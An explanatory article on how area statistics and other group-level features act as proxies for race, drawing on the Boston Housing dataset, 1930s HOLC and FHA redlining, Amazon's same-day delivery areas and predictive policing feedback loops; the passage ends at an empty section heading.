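# How Area Statistics, Business Types and Other Group Averages Act as Hidden Proxies for Race and Other Protected Attributes

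## How can data that describe no person reveal race or ethnicity?

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay, a driver will crash or a new employee will stay. Many of the numbers in these models describe a district, a school, a trade or a shop rather than a person, such as burglaries per thousand residents, an average exam result, or the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. These numbers can still reveal a good deal about someone's race or ethnic origin, because people of different origins tend to live, study, work and shop in different places. The problem is rarely obvious from the list of inputs, because none of them has to mention race.

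### Terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnic origin or sex, that the law forbids or restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The list varies by country. Britain's Equality Act has nine, including age, pregnancy and religion or belief (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*). United States law protects categories including race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth, according to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning.

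A feature is one input of a model, usually one column of a table. An aggregate feature, such as a district's crime rate, describes a group, place or institution as a whole. Most aggregate features start out as nonpersonal data, meaning data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. But when a lender copies a district's crime rate into an applicant's file, the rate becomes part of a personal record, even though it doesn't measure anything the applicant did.

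A proxy is a variable that carries information about another variable and can stand in for it. Proxies are common tools; economists, for example, use one pollutant to represent overall air quality. People disagree about when using a proxy amounts to discrimination. An unaware model is trained without the protected attribute as an input. Leaving the attribute out in the hope of making the model fair is called "fairness through unawareness".

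In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make a similar distinction for algorithms between formally treating members of a group differently and producing different outcomes for them, even unintentionally. An unaware model, which is not given the protected attribute, avoids formal unequal treatment, so most concerns about it are about disparate impact. The nearest British terms are direct and indirect discrimination, though Sargeant and Magnusson stress that direct discrimination is broader than disparate treatment and does not require intent.

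### Three conditions

An aggregate feature carries information about a protected attribute when three conditions hold. Groups must be unevenly distributed across areas or institutions. The aggregate must vary with that distribution, so places with different populations have different values. And a key, such as a postcode, school name or merchant code, must link a person or decision to the right value.

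In the United States, an address often tracks race, which is easy to overlook because an address looks like an administrative detail. Evolv, which built hiring recommendation systems, kept applicants' race out of the system that Xerox used. But one of the system's best predictors of how long an employee would stay was the distance from home to the office, which depends on the address. The law review article *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) reports that Xerox soon realised the system could still make racially discriminatory recommendations.

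### The two-district example

An invented town makes the arithmetic visible. It has two districts, North and South, and two groups of residents, A and B.

| | North | South | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Recorded crimes per 1,000 residents | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Each group makes up half the town, so someone guessing the group of a randomly chosen resident with no information is right 50% of the time. Suppose the guesser then learns only the crime rate where the resident lives. If it is 60, the resident lives in South, where 800 of 1,000 people belong to group B, so the best guess is B. If it is 20, the best guess is A. These guesses are right for 800 people in each district, or 1,600 of 2,000 (80%).

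The gain disappears if any of the three conditions is missing. If each district had 500 members of each group, the crime rate would still distinguish North from South, but that would no longer help predict a person's group. If both districts had 40 crimes per 1,000, the rate would not distinguish them. And if the file contained no address, nobody could look up which rate applied.

The size of the gap between the districts' crime rates hardly matters, because any model that can put a cut-off between the rates can separate the districts as well with rates of 20 and 21 as with 20 and 60. Height above sea level or the number of laundrettes would work equally well if it differed between the districts. You also can't tell from the crime rate who commits the crimes. Members of group B live in districts with an average crime rate of 52, and members of group A in districts with an average of 28, but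 these averages would be the same if every offender came from out of town.

The guess is wrong for 400 people. An insurer that charged more wherever the rate exceeded 40 would charge more to 800 of the 1,000 members of group B and 200 of the 1,000 members of group A. Those 200 members of group A would pay extra because of their district's rate, while the 200 members of group B in North would pay the lower price.

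### Decisions about places

So far, addresses have linked people to the crime rate, but the rate can also do harm without any personal records. Suppose a bank has a branch in each of the two districts, wants to close one, and consults a table that lists only the districts' crime rates. It closes the branch in South, so 800 members of group B and 200 members of group A lose their branch. Only the district's name links the crime rate to these people, and there are no personal records to inspect afterwards.

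In *Fairness Through Awareness*, an early and influential paper on fair classification, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) list practices they want to prevent. One is cutting off business with a segment of the population in which a protected group is over-represented. This can affect the group disproportionately even where it is a minority. If group B made up 10% of a town and 30% of one district, closing that district's branch would affect members of B at nearly four times the rate of everyone else. Dwork and colleagues describe the practice as a generalisation of redlining, which means refusing loans, insurance or services in certain districts, or offering them on worse terms, because of who lives there.

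### The Boston Housing dataset

The Boston Housing dataset, on which many students and researchers have tried out their models, is a real table with this structure. Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978) assembled it for *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, to estimate what households would pay for cleaner air. If two homes are alike in everything except the air, the difference in price should show what the air is worth to buyers. To hold everything else constant, they needed a good description of each neighbourhood, so they gathered figures for 506 census tracts (small areas that the US census uses) in and around Boston in 1970. They used thirteen other variables to try to explain the median value of owner-occupied homes in each tract. Each row describes a tract, not a person or a house. However, Bivand (2017) found in *Revisiting the Boston data set* that the smallest tract had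 only five owner-occupied one-family houses, and a median over five houses comes close to describing a household.

One of the thirteen variables is (B − 0.63)², where B is the Black share of the tract's residents. Harrison and Rubinfeld expected prices to fall as the share rose from low levels, if white buyers regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours, and to rise again at very high shares because of discrimination in the housing market. They therefore used a parabola with its lowest point at 63%. In their main equation, which estimates the logarithm of the median home value, the term has a coefficient of 0.36. The estimated median value is therefore about 15% higher in a tract with no Black residents than in an otherwise identical tract where 63% of residents are Black.

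Later versions of the data multiply the term by 1,000 and store the result in a column named B. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, describes this column as "non-invertible" because a parabola takes the same value at two different shares. That is only partly right, since the value is ambiguous only for shares between 26% and 100%. Any value above 136.9 corresponds to exactly one share below 26%, so a reader can calculate the tract's share of Black residents from it. For example, an entry of 392.83 means that 0.3% of residents were Black.

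Other columns, such as the crime rate and the share of residents of "lower status", carry related information less directly. Harrison and Rubinfeld computed lower status from census figures on how many adults had no high school education and how many of the employed men were labourers. Across the 506 tracts, the Black share has a correlation of 0.36 with the crime rate, 0.31 with lower status, 0.41 with the property tax rate and 0.43 with access to radial highways. These correlations are moderate. The largest accounts for about 18% of the variation, whereas in the two-district town the crime rate determines the share of group B completely.

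The dataset became a standard mainly because it was small and free and came with an obvious number to predict. A 1980 book by Belsley and colleagues reprinted it, and StatLib, an online archive at Carnegie Mellon University, distributed it. Bivand counts almost 400 journal references to the original paper, mostly from data analysts testing estimation methods. The University of Toronto's *The Boston Housing Dataset* offers it as a test case for learning methods, and scikit-learn included a function that loaded it with one line of code.

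In July 2017, Reina (2017), in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, asked the scikit-learn developers to switch to house prices from Ames because of the column on Black residents. The developers took no decisive action until users raised the matter again in 2020. By that October, contributors had removed the data from the library's examples and tests, and a message on the scikit-learn mailing list, *About the Boston housing prices dataset* (2020), asked whether to deprecate the loading function, hide it, or keep it and explain the problem. The developers deprecated the function in version 1.0 and scheduled its removal for version 1.2. They explained in scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* that Harrison and Rubinfeld had engineered the column on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices, and that their study of air quality did not adequately show that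 this assumption was valid.

The summary of the assumption is rough, since the original paper refers to white prejudice and market discrimination. The complaint about evidence is better founded. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, from Fairlearn, a project that builds tools for assessing fairness, points out that the 1978 paper gives no basis for the 63% threshold. It also distinguishes two uses of the data. An economist who wants to isolate the effect of pollution has a reason to include the racial make-up of a tract. A model that only has to predict prices will reproduce whatever pattern of segregation helps the prediction, and part of a good benchmark score then comes from doing so. The harm would begin only when someone used such a model to value homes or set loan terms.

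### Redundant encoding

Some maintainers took a smaller step and deleted only the offending column. ISLP's *Boston Data*, which accompanies a statistics textbook, omits the Black share but keeps the crime rate and the lower-status share, leaving 13 columns where R Documentation's *Boston* has 14. Fairlearn warns that dropping columns this way does not remove the signal, because related columns can serve as proxies for one another.

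This is called redundant encoding. Hardt and colleagues define it as "ways of predicting protected attributes from other features", a definition that appears in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). The two-district town is the extreme case. Adding a column for the share of group B, 0.2 in North and 0.8 in South, and then deleting it would lose no information, because a crime rate of 20 always goes with 0.2 and a rate of 60 with 0.8. Dwork and colleagues add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. In their example, a study of Facebook users predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting the entry on his own profile would almost surely not have hidden his interest.

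Many columns can also encode a protected attribute together, even if each is only weakly related to it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States were slightly more common among women. One such visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains hundreds of such clues. Suppose that two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of *n* features, and that the features are normally distributed and independent within each group. The best guess of a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 54% for one feature, 69% for 25, 84% for 100 and 98% for 400. If developers remove the protected attribute from a model that relied on it, the retrained model will tend to reconstruct the attribute from the remaining columns.

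Area statistics do not add up like this, because they all depend on the same address. In the two-district town, a hundred more district-level columns would leave the guess at 80%, because they can only separate North from South. The guess can improve only if the areas are smaller or the model also has facts that vary within a district, such as surnames. In the Boston data, the tax rate and highway access have a correlation of 0.91, so the second adds little to the first. Deleting one area column also achieves little, because the others contain nearly all the same information.

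Leaving out the protected attribute can still reduce disparities. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested this on four public-policy problems. Omitting the attribute reduced disparities somewhat in two, did not change them in a third and made them slightly worse in the fourth. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025), Höltgen and Oliver report more favourable results. Across several datasets, they found models without the attribute that were almost as accurate as models with it and had smaller gaps between groups. Part of their explanation is that logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, can turn a difference between groups in the training data into a larger difference in decisions when group membership is an input.

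## How did redlining write race into maps?

The crime rate in the two-district town can stand in for race only because the two groups already live apart. American cities in the 1930s were segregated in the same way, and two federal agencies turned that segregation into grades for whole neighbourhoods. Both agencies openly used race as a reason for a low grade.

Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in 1933 to rescue people who had fallen behind on their mortgages in the Depression. By June 1936 it had bought more than a million loans from lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. HOLC began surveying cities for its maps in September 1935, after refinancing about 90% of those loans, so the maps cannot have guided most of its lending. The surveys were meant to show how risky its existing loans were and how best to sell the houses it had repossessed.

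### Four grades

HOLC agents covered more than 200 cities with the help of local estate agents and lenders. In Cleveland, 19 estate agents helped inspect and describe 189 areas, and a smaller group then reviewed the whole map (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, *The HOLC Maps*, 2023). For each area, the agents filled in a form on the age and condition of the houses, prices and rents, residents' usual occupations and incomes, the supply of mortgage money, and racial and ethnic make-up. The HOLC asked them to quantify the "infiltration" of Black and foreign-born people (Nelson, *Mapping Inequality*). Each area then received one of four grades.

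| Grade | Colour | How the HOLC described the area | How lenders treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | New and well planned, not yet fully built up | Largest loans, up to 75–80% of the appraised value |
| B | Blue | Fully built, "like a 1935 automobile" | Loans 10–15% below the limit |
| C | Yellow | Ageing, with "infiltration of a lower grade population" | Lower loans relative to value |
| D | Red | The changes under way in C areas had already happened | Strictest terms, and from some lenders no loans |

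The HOLC called the result a "fair and composite opinion" of well-qualified local people, and race often swayed that opinion. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2017), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, quote an agent in Tacoma, Washington, who thought a red area might have been graded "low yellow" if not for its Black and "low class Foreign" families. An agent in New Haven marked an area down because all its residents were Jewish. In Richmond, Virginia, a white area received a C instead of a B because it was too close to a Black one. In Camden, New Jersey, a white area beside a Black one kept its A because high walls separated them. Nelson also notes that agents often listed restrictive covenants, deed clauses that barred sales to people of colour, as a favourable influence.

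Fishback and colleagues found from the 1930 census that, in nine large northern cities, 97% of Black residents and 49% of white residents lived in areas that the HOLC would colour red. Because most residents were white, Black people made up only 18% of those in red areas, compared with about 10% of the whole sample and 0.6% of those everywhere else. A red address was therefore weak evidence that someone was Black, but any other address was strong evidence that they were not. A lender who refused everyone in red areas would have shut out nearly all the Black residents and about half the white ones.

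### The Federal Housing Administration

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress founded in 1934, insured private lenders' loans. In return, lenders had to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller deposits. The law allowed the FHA to insure only "economically sound" loans. The agency expected house prices to fall when a neighbourhood's racial make-up changed, so it refused to insure loans where such a change looked possible.

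In 1938, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) told valuers to find out whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived nearby and to predict whether those groups would move in, according to a passage in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federal Housing Administration (FHA) Underwriting Manual, 1938*. Another passage, in Who Built America?'s *A Government Guide to Redlining*, recommends covenants barring occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended".

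Race also entered ratings under headings that sound neutral. In its *Underwriting Manual*, the Federal Housing Administration put schools under "Adequacy of Civic, Social, and Commercial Centers" and told valuers to regard a neighbourhood as less stable if its children had to attend school with many pupils of "an incompatible racial element". Under "Appeal", it told them that families enjoy the company of others with similar racial characteristics. Anyone who later saw only the rating for appeal could not have known that it took race into account.

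The FHA also used aggregate statistics. By the end of 1935, federal relief agencies had compiled block-by-block housing inventories for 152 cities. The FHA had already tested such data in a study of all 1,167 blocks in Peoria, Illinois. For cities without an inventory, its principal housing economist, Homer Hoyt, suggested using rents as a proxy for neighbourhood quality.

The agency destroyed its loan records, so scholars long had to guess where the loans went. For *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) searched county land registers in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro, North Carolina. They found more than 16,000 loans that the HOLC had made or the FHA had insured, and plotted them on the HOLC's maps.

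| Share in areas the HOLC coloured red | Home owners (1940) | HOLC loans (1933–36) | FHA-insured loans (1935–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 23.4% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Peoria | 29.8% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
| Greensboro | 18.6% | 17.1% | 1.2% |

The HOLC lent in the areas that it later graded worst. In Greensboro, Black people made up 22.9% of home owners and 21.5% of the HOLC's borrowers. The FHA insured only one loan to a Black borrower there, although the city had about 1,300 Black home owners. In Baltimore it insured 25, several of them in Morgan Park, a well-off and isolated neighbourhood that a Black college had developed, with covenants that allowed only Black residents. The Morgan Park loans fit the FHA's manual, since the agency objected above all to racially mixed neighbourhoods, but hardly any developers built new suburbs for Black buyers.

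### Did the maps do the damage?

Low-graded neighbourhoods did badly for decades afterwards, but this is weak evidence that the maps harmed them, because the graders gave low marks to places that were already losing value. Aaronson and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the maps from this existing decline. They compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of each grade border in 149 cities, using censuses from 1910 to 2010. People in neighbouring strips have much the same access to jobs, transport and shops, so differences in access cannot explain a gap between the strips.

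But the two sides already differed before the maps existed. At borders between C and D areas, the Black share of residents was 3 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 7 points higher in 1930. So the economists compared the real borders with imaginary ones, which they made by laying a grid over each city and using the lines away from any real border. They gave most weight to the imaginary borders whose two sides had been diverging in the same way as those of real borders before 1930. As a separate check, they kept only the real borders that their statistical model rated least likely to exist. The two sides of such a border had looked alike until 1930, and an agent may have drawn it along a main road just to close off an area.

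Compared with the imaginary borders, C–D borders had an extra gap in the Black share that peaked at 11.2 points in 1970 and was still 2 to 3 points between 1990 and 2010. At the unlikely borders, the gap was 9.1 points in 1970 and just under 2 in 2010. Even at borders between B and C areas, where hardly any Black people had lived on either side, a gap of more than 8 points had opened by 1970. Home ownership, house values and rents also fell behind on the lower-graded side. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that, from 1950 to 1980, the maps accounted for 15% to 30% of the difference between whole C and D areas in Black share and home ownership, and 40% of the difference in house values.

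Fishback and colleagues object that this method works only if the graders sometimes put their lines in the wrong place. If local estate agents could tell which streets were heading for decline and which only looked similar in the census, the method attributes to the map a decline that the agents foresaw. Some evidence supports this objection. In 1930, house prices were already 9% lower on the D side of future C–D borders than on the C side, and the gap widened over the next ten years.

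Comparing mapped cities with unmapped ones largely avoids this objection, because the mapmakers' skill at judging streets can't explain a gap between the two groups. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above that size with 26 unmapped ones just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the others, a relative loss of 5 percentage points. But the evidence comes from only 53 small cities, and it doesn't show who used the maps or how.

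That gap matters because the HOLC made few copies and tried to keep them inside the government. One Chicago real estate official wrote to its survey director that he hoped to "borrow" a map when the director wasn't looking. Aaronson and colleagues take the letter as a sign that maps got out, while Amy Hillier, who found it, takes it as proof that the HOLC had a rule against sharing them. The FHA did receive copies between 1937 and 1940. But in the three cities with loan records, it had since 1935 avoided the areas that the HOLC later marked red, and Fishback and colleagues saw little change after the HOLC finished the maps. This is good evidence that the maps did not influence the FHA's lending in those cities before 1940, but it does not show what happened to the neighbourhoods later or what other lenders did.

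The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than the argument suggests. In Chicago, the one city where a comparable FHA map survives, about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps, so a comparison across HOLC borders may also pick up the effects of the FHA's refusals. The case against the FHA, which rests on its own written rules and on where its loans went, is the stronger of the two. The HOLC's maps probably had a separate effect, but this is less certain. In *City Survey Program*, Markley prefers to read the maps as evidence of how the property business thought about race and place.

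Fishback and colleagues also estimated how much of the concentration of Black people in red areas came from prejudice in drawing the borders. They looked for Black households clustered just inside the red side of a border, and moved households across the line on paper to undo the clustering. This bias could explain between 4% and 20% of the concentration. Most Black families lived deep inside districts with cheap, crowded and run-down housing, which met the HOLC's criteria for a D anyway. Discrimination in jobs, schools and housing had put those families there, so the grades weren't neutral. But a grader who ignored race and looked only at rents and repairs would still have coloured most of the same people red.

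### From race to area

Explicit racial wording was the first part of redlining to disappear. The FHA openly advocated segregation from 1935 to 1949, and the realtors' code of ethics required members to keep minorities out of new neighbourhoods until 1950, according to a text hosted by Columbia University. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 then banned racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. Lenders could no longer mark an area down because Black families lived there, but they could still consider the age of the houses, local rents and residents' incomes, all of which the HOLC's forms had recorded alongside race. In the nine-city surveys, the average rent was about $36 in yellow areas and $20 in red ones, so removing the racial entries would have left much of the basis for the grades in place.

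Community groups had complained that banks took deposits from older city neighbourhoods and lent the money elsewhere. Congress responded with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which required lenders to publish the number and value of their mortgages by census tract or postal area. Redlining was a refusal to lend by area, so counting loans by area was a direct way to detect it, and nobody had to record a borrower's race. But if a bank in the two-district town made 90 loans in North and 30 in South, the published figures would show the gap between the districts but not how many of the 30 loans went to members of group B. Lenders began reporting applicants' race only with the figures for 1990.

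The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 went further and told regulators to examine whether banks met the credit needs of the whole area they served, including low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Congress used an area's income, though the complaint had largely been about race. By 2010 the gap in home ownership was 2.3 percentage points at C–D borders but still 6.4 points at B–C borders. Aaronson and colleagues suggest that the law may have helped red (D) areas more than yellow (C) ones because more poor people lived in them, but they can't confirm this, since the law took effect everywhere at once.

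### Why the sorting lasts

The dissimilarity index, a common measure of segregation, is the percentage of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread across districts in the same proportions. In the invented two-district town, 600 of the 1,000 members of group B would have to move from South to North, so the index is 60. Using the 2020 census, taken more than fifty years after the Fair Housing Act, the sociologists John Logan and Brian Stults calculated an average index of about 55 between Black and white residents of American metropolitan areas, only a little lower than the invented town's.

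The differences between areas with different grades have shrunk more than segregation has. In 1930, Black people made up 14.6% of residents in D areas and 1.5% in C areas. In 2010, the figures were 35.7% and 29.0%. The gap narrowed mainly because C areas became more like D areas.

Banning a rule changes later decisions but leaves in place the houses, debts and savings that earlier ones produced. Where credit was scarce, house prices could fall below the cost of rebuilding, and owners then had little reason to pay for repairs. Families without access to a mortgage often bought "on contract", which meant they owned nothing until the last payment and could lose everything by missing one. Meanwhile, households with FHA loans were paying off new houses in the suburbs. Their children could start with more money, and house prices now sort buyers by race without anyone asking about it. Public housing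 sites, motorway routes and zoning also contributed, and Nelson calls redlining a cause of present inequality, but not the only one.

### Amazon's delivery areas

In April 2016 Bloomberg mapped where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to Prime subscribers. In Boston the service skipped the Roxbury neighborhood, where about 59% of residents were Black and 15% white, but covered the ZIP codes on every side (Fortune, 2016). In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by the Eticas Foundation.

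Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. NPR (2016) quoted Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, as saying, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." GeekWire reported that Amazon had started with ZIP codes where many Prime members already lived, and Berman called Roxbury an "anomaly". His denial may well be accurate, but Prime costs money, and the three excluded Boston ZIP codes were among the city's poorest. The number of members per ZIP code could therefore follow income, and through income race, even if Amazon's data had no field for either. Bloomberg's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from income, because it counted only who lived where.

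Within days, Amazon agreed to cover all of Boston, and in early May it extended same-day delivery to every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered the service, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016). A neighbourhood's access in those cities no longer depended on how many Prime members lived there.

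## What does an area's crime rate measure, and how does it come to track race?

The crime rates in the two-district town, 20 and 60 per 1,000 residents, were simply part of the set-up. A real police force has to produce such figures, and offences drop out along the way. Either someone tells the police or an officer comes across the offence, and then the police have to accept the report and enter it in their files. For one kind of offence in one area, the result is

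recorded offences = *N* × (*r* × *a* + *d*)

where *N* is the number of offences committed, *r* the share that people report, *a* the share of those reports that the police accept and enter, and *d* the share that nobody reports but officers discover. Two areas can have different crime rates because any of these four quantities differs, and the published rate doesn't show which. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, therefore treat police records as a mixture of crime, policing strategy and relations between police and residents.

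The share of crimes that victims report to the police varies widely by offence. In an American household survey that covers both reported and unreported crimes, victims in 2018 had reported 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). Police also vary in which reports they accept. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

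### Equal offences, unequal records

Drug offences show the problem most clearly. Buyer and seller both want to avoid the police, so *r* is close to zero and officers discover nearly every recorded offence themselves. Suppose North and South each have 100 drug offences a year, but the police patrol South more heavily.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences committed | 100 | 100 |
| Share that police detect | 10% | 30% |
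| Recorded drug offences | 10 | 30 |

South now appears to have three times North's drug problem. A true count of offences would be 100 in both districts, so it would not help anyone guess a resident's group. Unequal policing has made the recorded count a proxy for group, because anyone who sees it can tell the districts apart and guess a resident's group correctly 80% of the time.

Lum and Isaac found a similar gap in Oakland, California, when they compared the police department's 2010 drug records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the same data to compare two areas. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, which is 87 times as many as the 7 in a randomly chosen area. Its estimated drug use was about 1.6 times as high, at 3.69 incidents a day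 compared with 2.36.

Lum and Isaac then ran the records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a widely used American program that forecasts where crime will happen. As in earthquake models, each crime temporarily raises the forecast for the surrounding area. The algorithm picked mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods for extra patrols, although surveys find that people of all races use drugs at similar rates.

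PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. But The Markup (2021), a news organisation, obtained PredPol's forecasts and found nearly 9,600 drug-related ones in Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald replied that police agencies decide how to use the software.

### The feedback loop

Forecasting software can also widen the gap in recorded crime between areas. It predicts crime where past records cluster, commanders send patrols there, and the next forecast uses the crimes those patrols record.

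Suppose the town has 40 patrols and each detects 1% of the drug offences in its district. North has 10 patrols and South has 30, which gives the detection rates in the table. If the police chief divides next year's patrols in proportion to this year's records, North gets 10 and South 30 again. The gap never closes, because North never gets the extra patrols that would detect more of its offences. Now suppose South has slightly more offences, 110 against 100. A fair division would put 21 of the 40 patrols there. But under the chief's method, the ratio of South's patrols to North's grows by a factor of 1.1 each year, and after ten years South has about 35.

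Ensign and colleagues proved a general version of this using an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in two areas. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls depends only on the starting balls and chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up visiting only the area with the 11% rate.

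They also tested the urn model on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model ended up sending it 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records from places that police visit often. If officers go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the department would drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares. They acknowledge that the remedy might fail if officers don't discover crime, or residents don't report it, at its true rate in each area.

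There is much less evidence that the loop operates at full strength in practice. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of PredPol's forecasts, although The Markup could not tell how complete the records were. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes an experiment in Pittsburgh in which, according to Akpinar and colleagues, some 20,000 patrols led to four arrests. Patrols that rarely produce a record can't distort the next forecast much. The loop is most plausible for offences that officers find by stopping and searching people.

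Officers' memories of past forecasts can also affect where they patrol. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), one speaker warned that an officer may concentrate on an area after seeing many forecasts for it, even without a current forecast or a tip. Removing arrests from the training data would not prevent that.

### When victims do the reporting

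Companies that sell forecasting software often reply that they use victims' reports rather than arrests. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether that solves the problem. They used a survey that asked about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had told the police. From the answers they simulated six years of crime across 19 districts. They then fitted a model much like PredPol's to the reported crimes alone. Each day, the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

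| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Victims per 1,000 residents | 180 | 130 |
| Share of victims who report | 13% | 28% |
| Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | 23 | 36 |
| Hot spots chosen, as a share of the true number | 20.4% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had more victims per resident than Kennedy but fewer who reported the crime to the police, so differences in reporting alone reversed the order of the two districts. The model missed most of Usaquén's hot spots and selected too many in Kennedy. In a third district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, a square had to have 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

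Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate gave many districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares, because the correction multiplies every forecast in a district by the same factor. A better correction would need a separate survey for each of several hundred small areas.

This kind of error does not necessarily make minority areas look worse. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults between Black people, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Another study they cite found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's level of disadvantage and how likely victims there are to report a crime. Anyone who uses an area's crime rate therefore has to find out which way reporting skews it in that area.

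### What PredPol forecast

The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. For each place, the reporters compared the 5% of census block groups (areas of 600 to 3,000 people) that had the most forecasts with the place as a whole. In 32 of the 38, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of these most-targeted areas than of the whole city or county. Black residents were over-represented in 25 places, Latino residents in 21 and white residents in 8.

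Across all block groups the pattern was weaker. The typical correlation between the number of forecasts and the Black share of residents was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for the Latino share and −0.26 for the white share. Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, which measure 500 feet on each side, so these figures probably understate the link. In 36 of 46 mostly white block groups whose population had changed little since 2010, the forecasts fell most often on the blocks with more Black or Latino residents. Ten places did not follow the trend. In some of them, many forecasts were for the car parks of shopping centres in well-off white areas.

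MacDonald said that the software had no information about who lived where, and that some areas got more boxes because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". If he is right, the boxes still tracked race, but because of *N* and *r* rather than *d*. The Markup could not determine the cause because it could not measure how much crime went unrecorded. It also could not link the forecasts to arrests. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup's follow-up on Plainfield, found that fewer than 1% of the forecasts matched a reported crime.

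### Baltimore and other recent work

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020. Their inspector general had found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute's July 2026 review, *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*. A randomised trial of a different, home-made model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent simulation, complicates the racial part of the story. It modeled 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using real crime records, comparing PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recent crimes are densest. The simulation planned each day's patrols using crimes that earlier patrols had detected and, in half of the scenarios, crimes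 that residents had reported.

PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of eight scenarios, and it usually had the smaller average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods. But in all eight scenarios, it concentrated patrols in fewer neighbourhoods over time. Traditional hot-spot maps showed the same feedback loop, so a city that switched to them would not avoid it.

The same software in the same city can produce crime scores that rise or fall with the Black share of residents, depending on which crime records it uses. When PredPol used records of aggravated assault, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used records of all crimes, they shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and eight of the ten neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were white.

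Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as the true record of crime and assumed a 40% chance that residents would report an offence in any neighbourhood. Their simulation therefore tests the loop but leaves out any bias already in the records. They also did not account for the possibility that patrols deter crime.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) uses the records instead, grouping areas with similar crime patterns and flagging any whose reporting differs from the rest of its group. Auditors can use the flags to decide where to look, but not to estimate how much crime is missing from the records, because similar areas may share the same gaps.

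### Crimes that the police do count well

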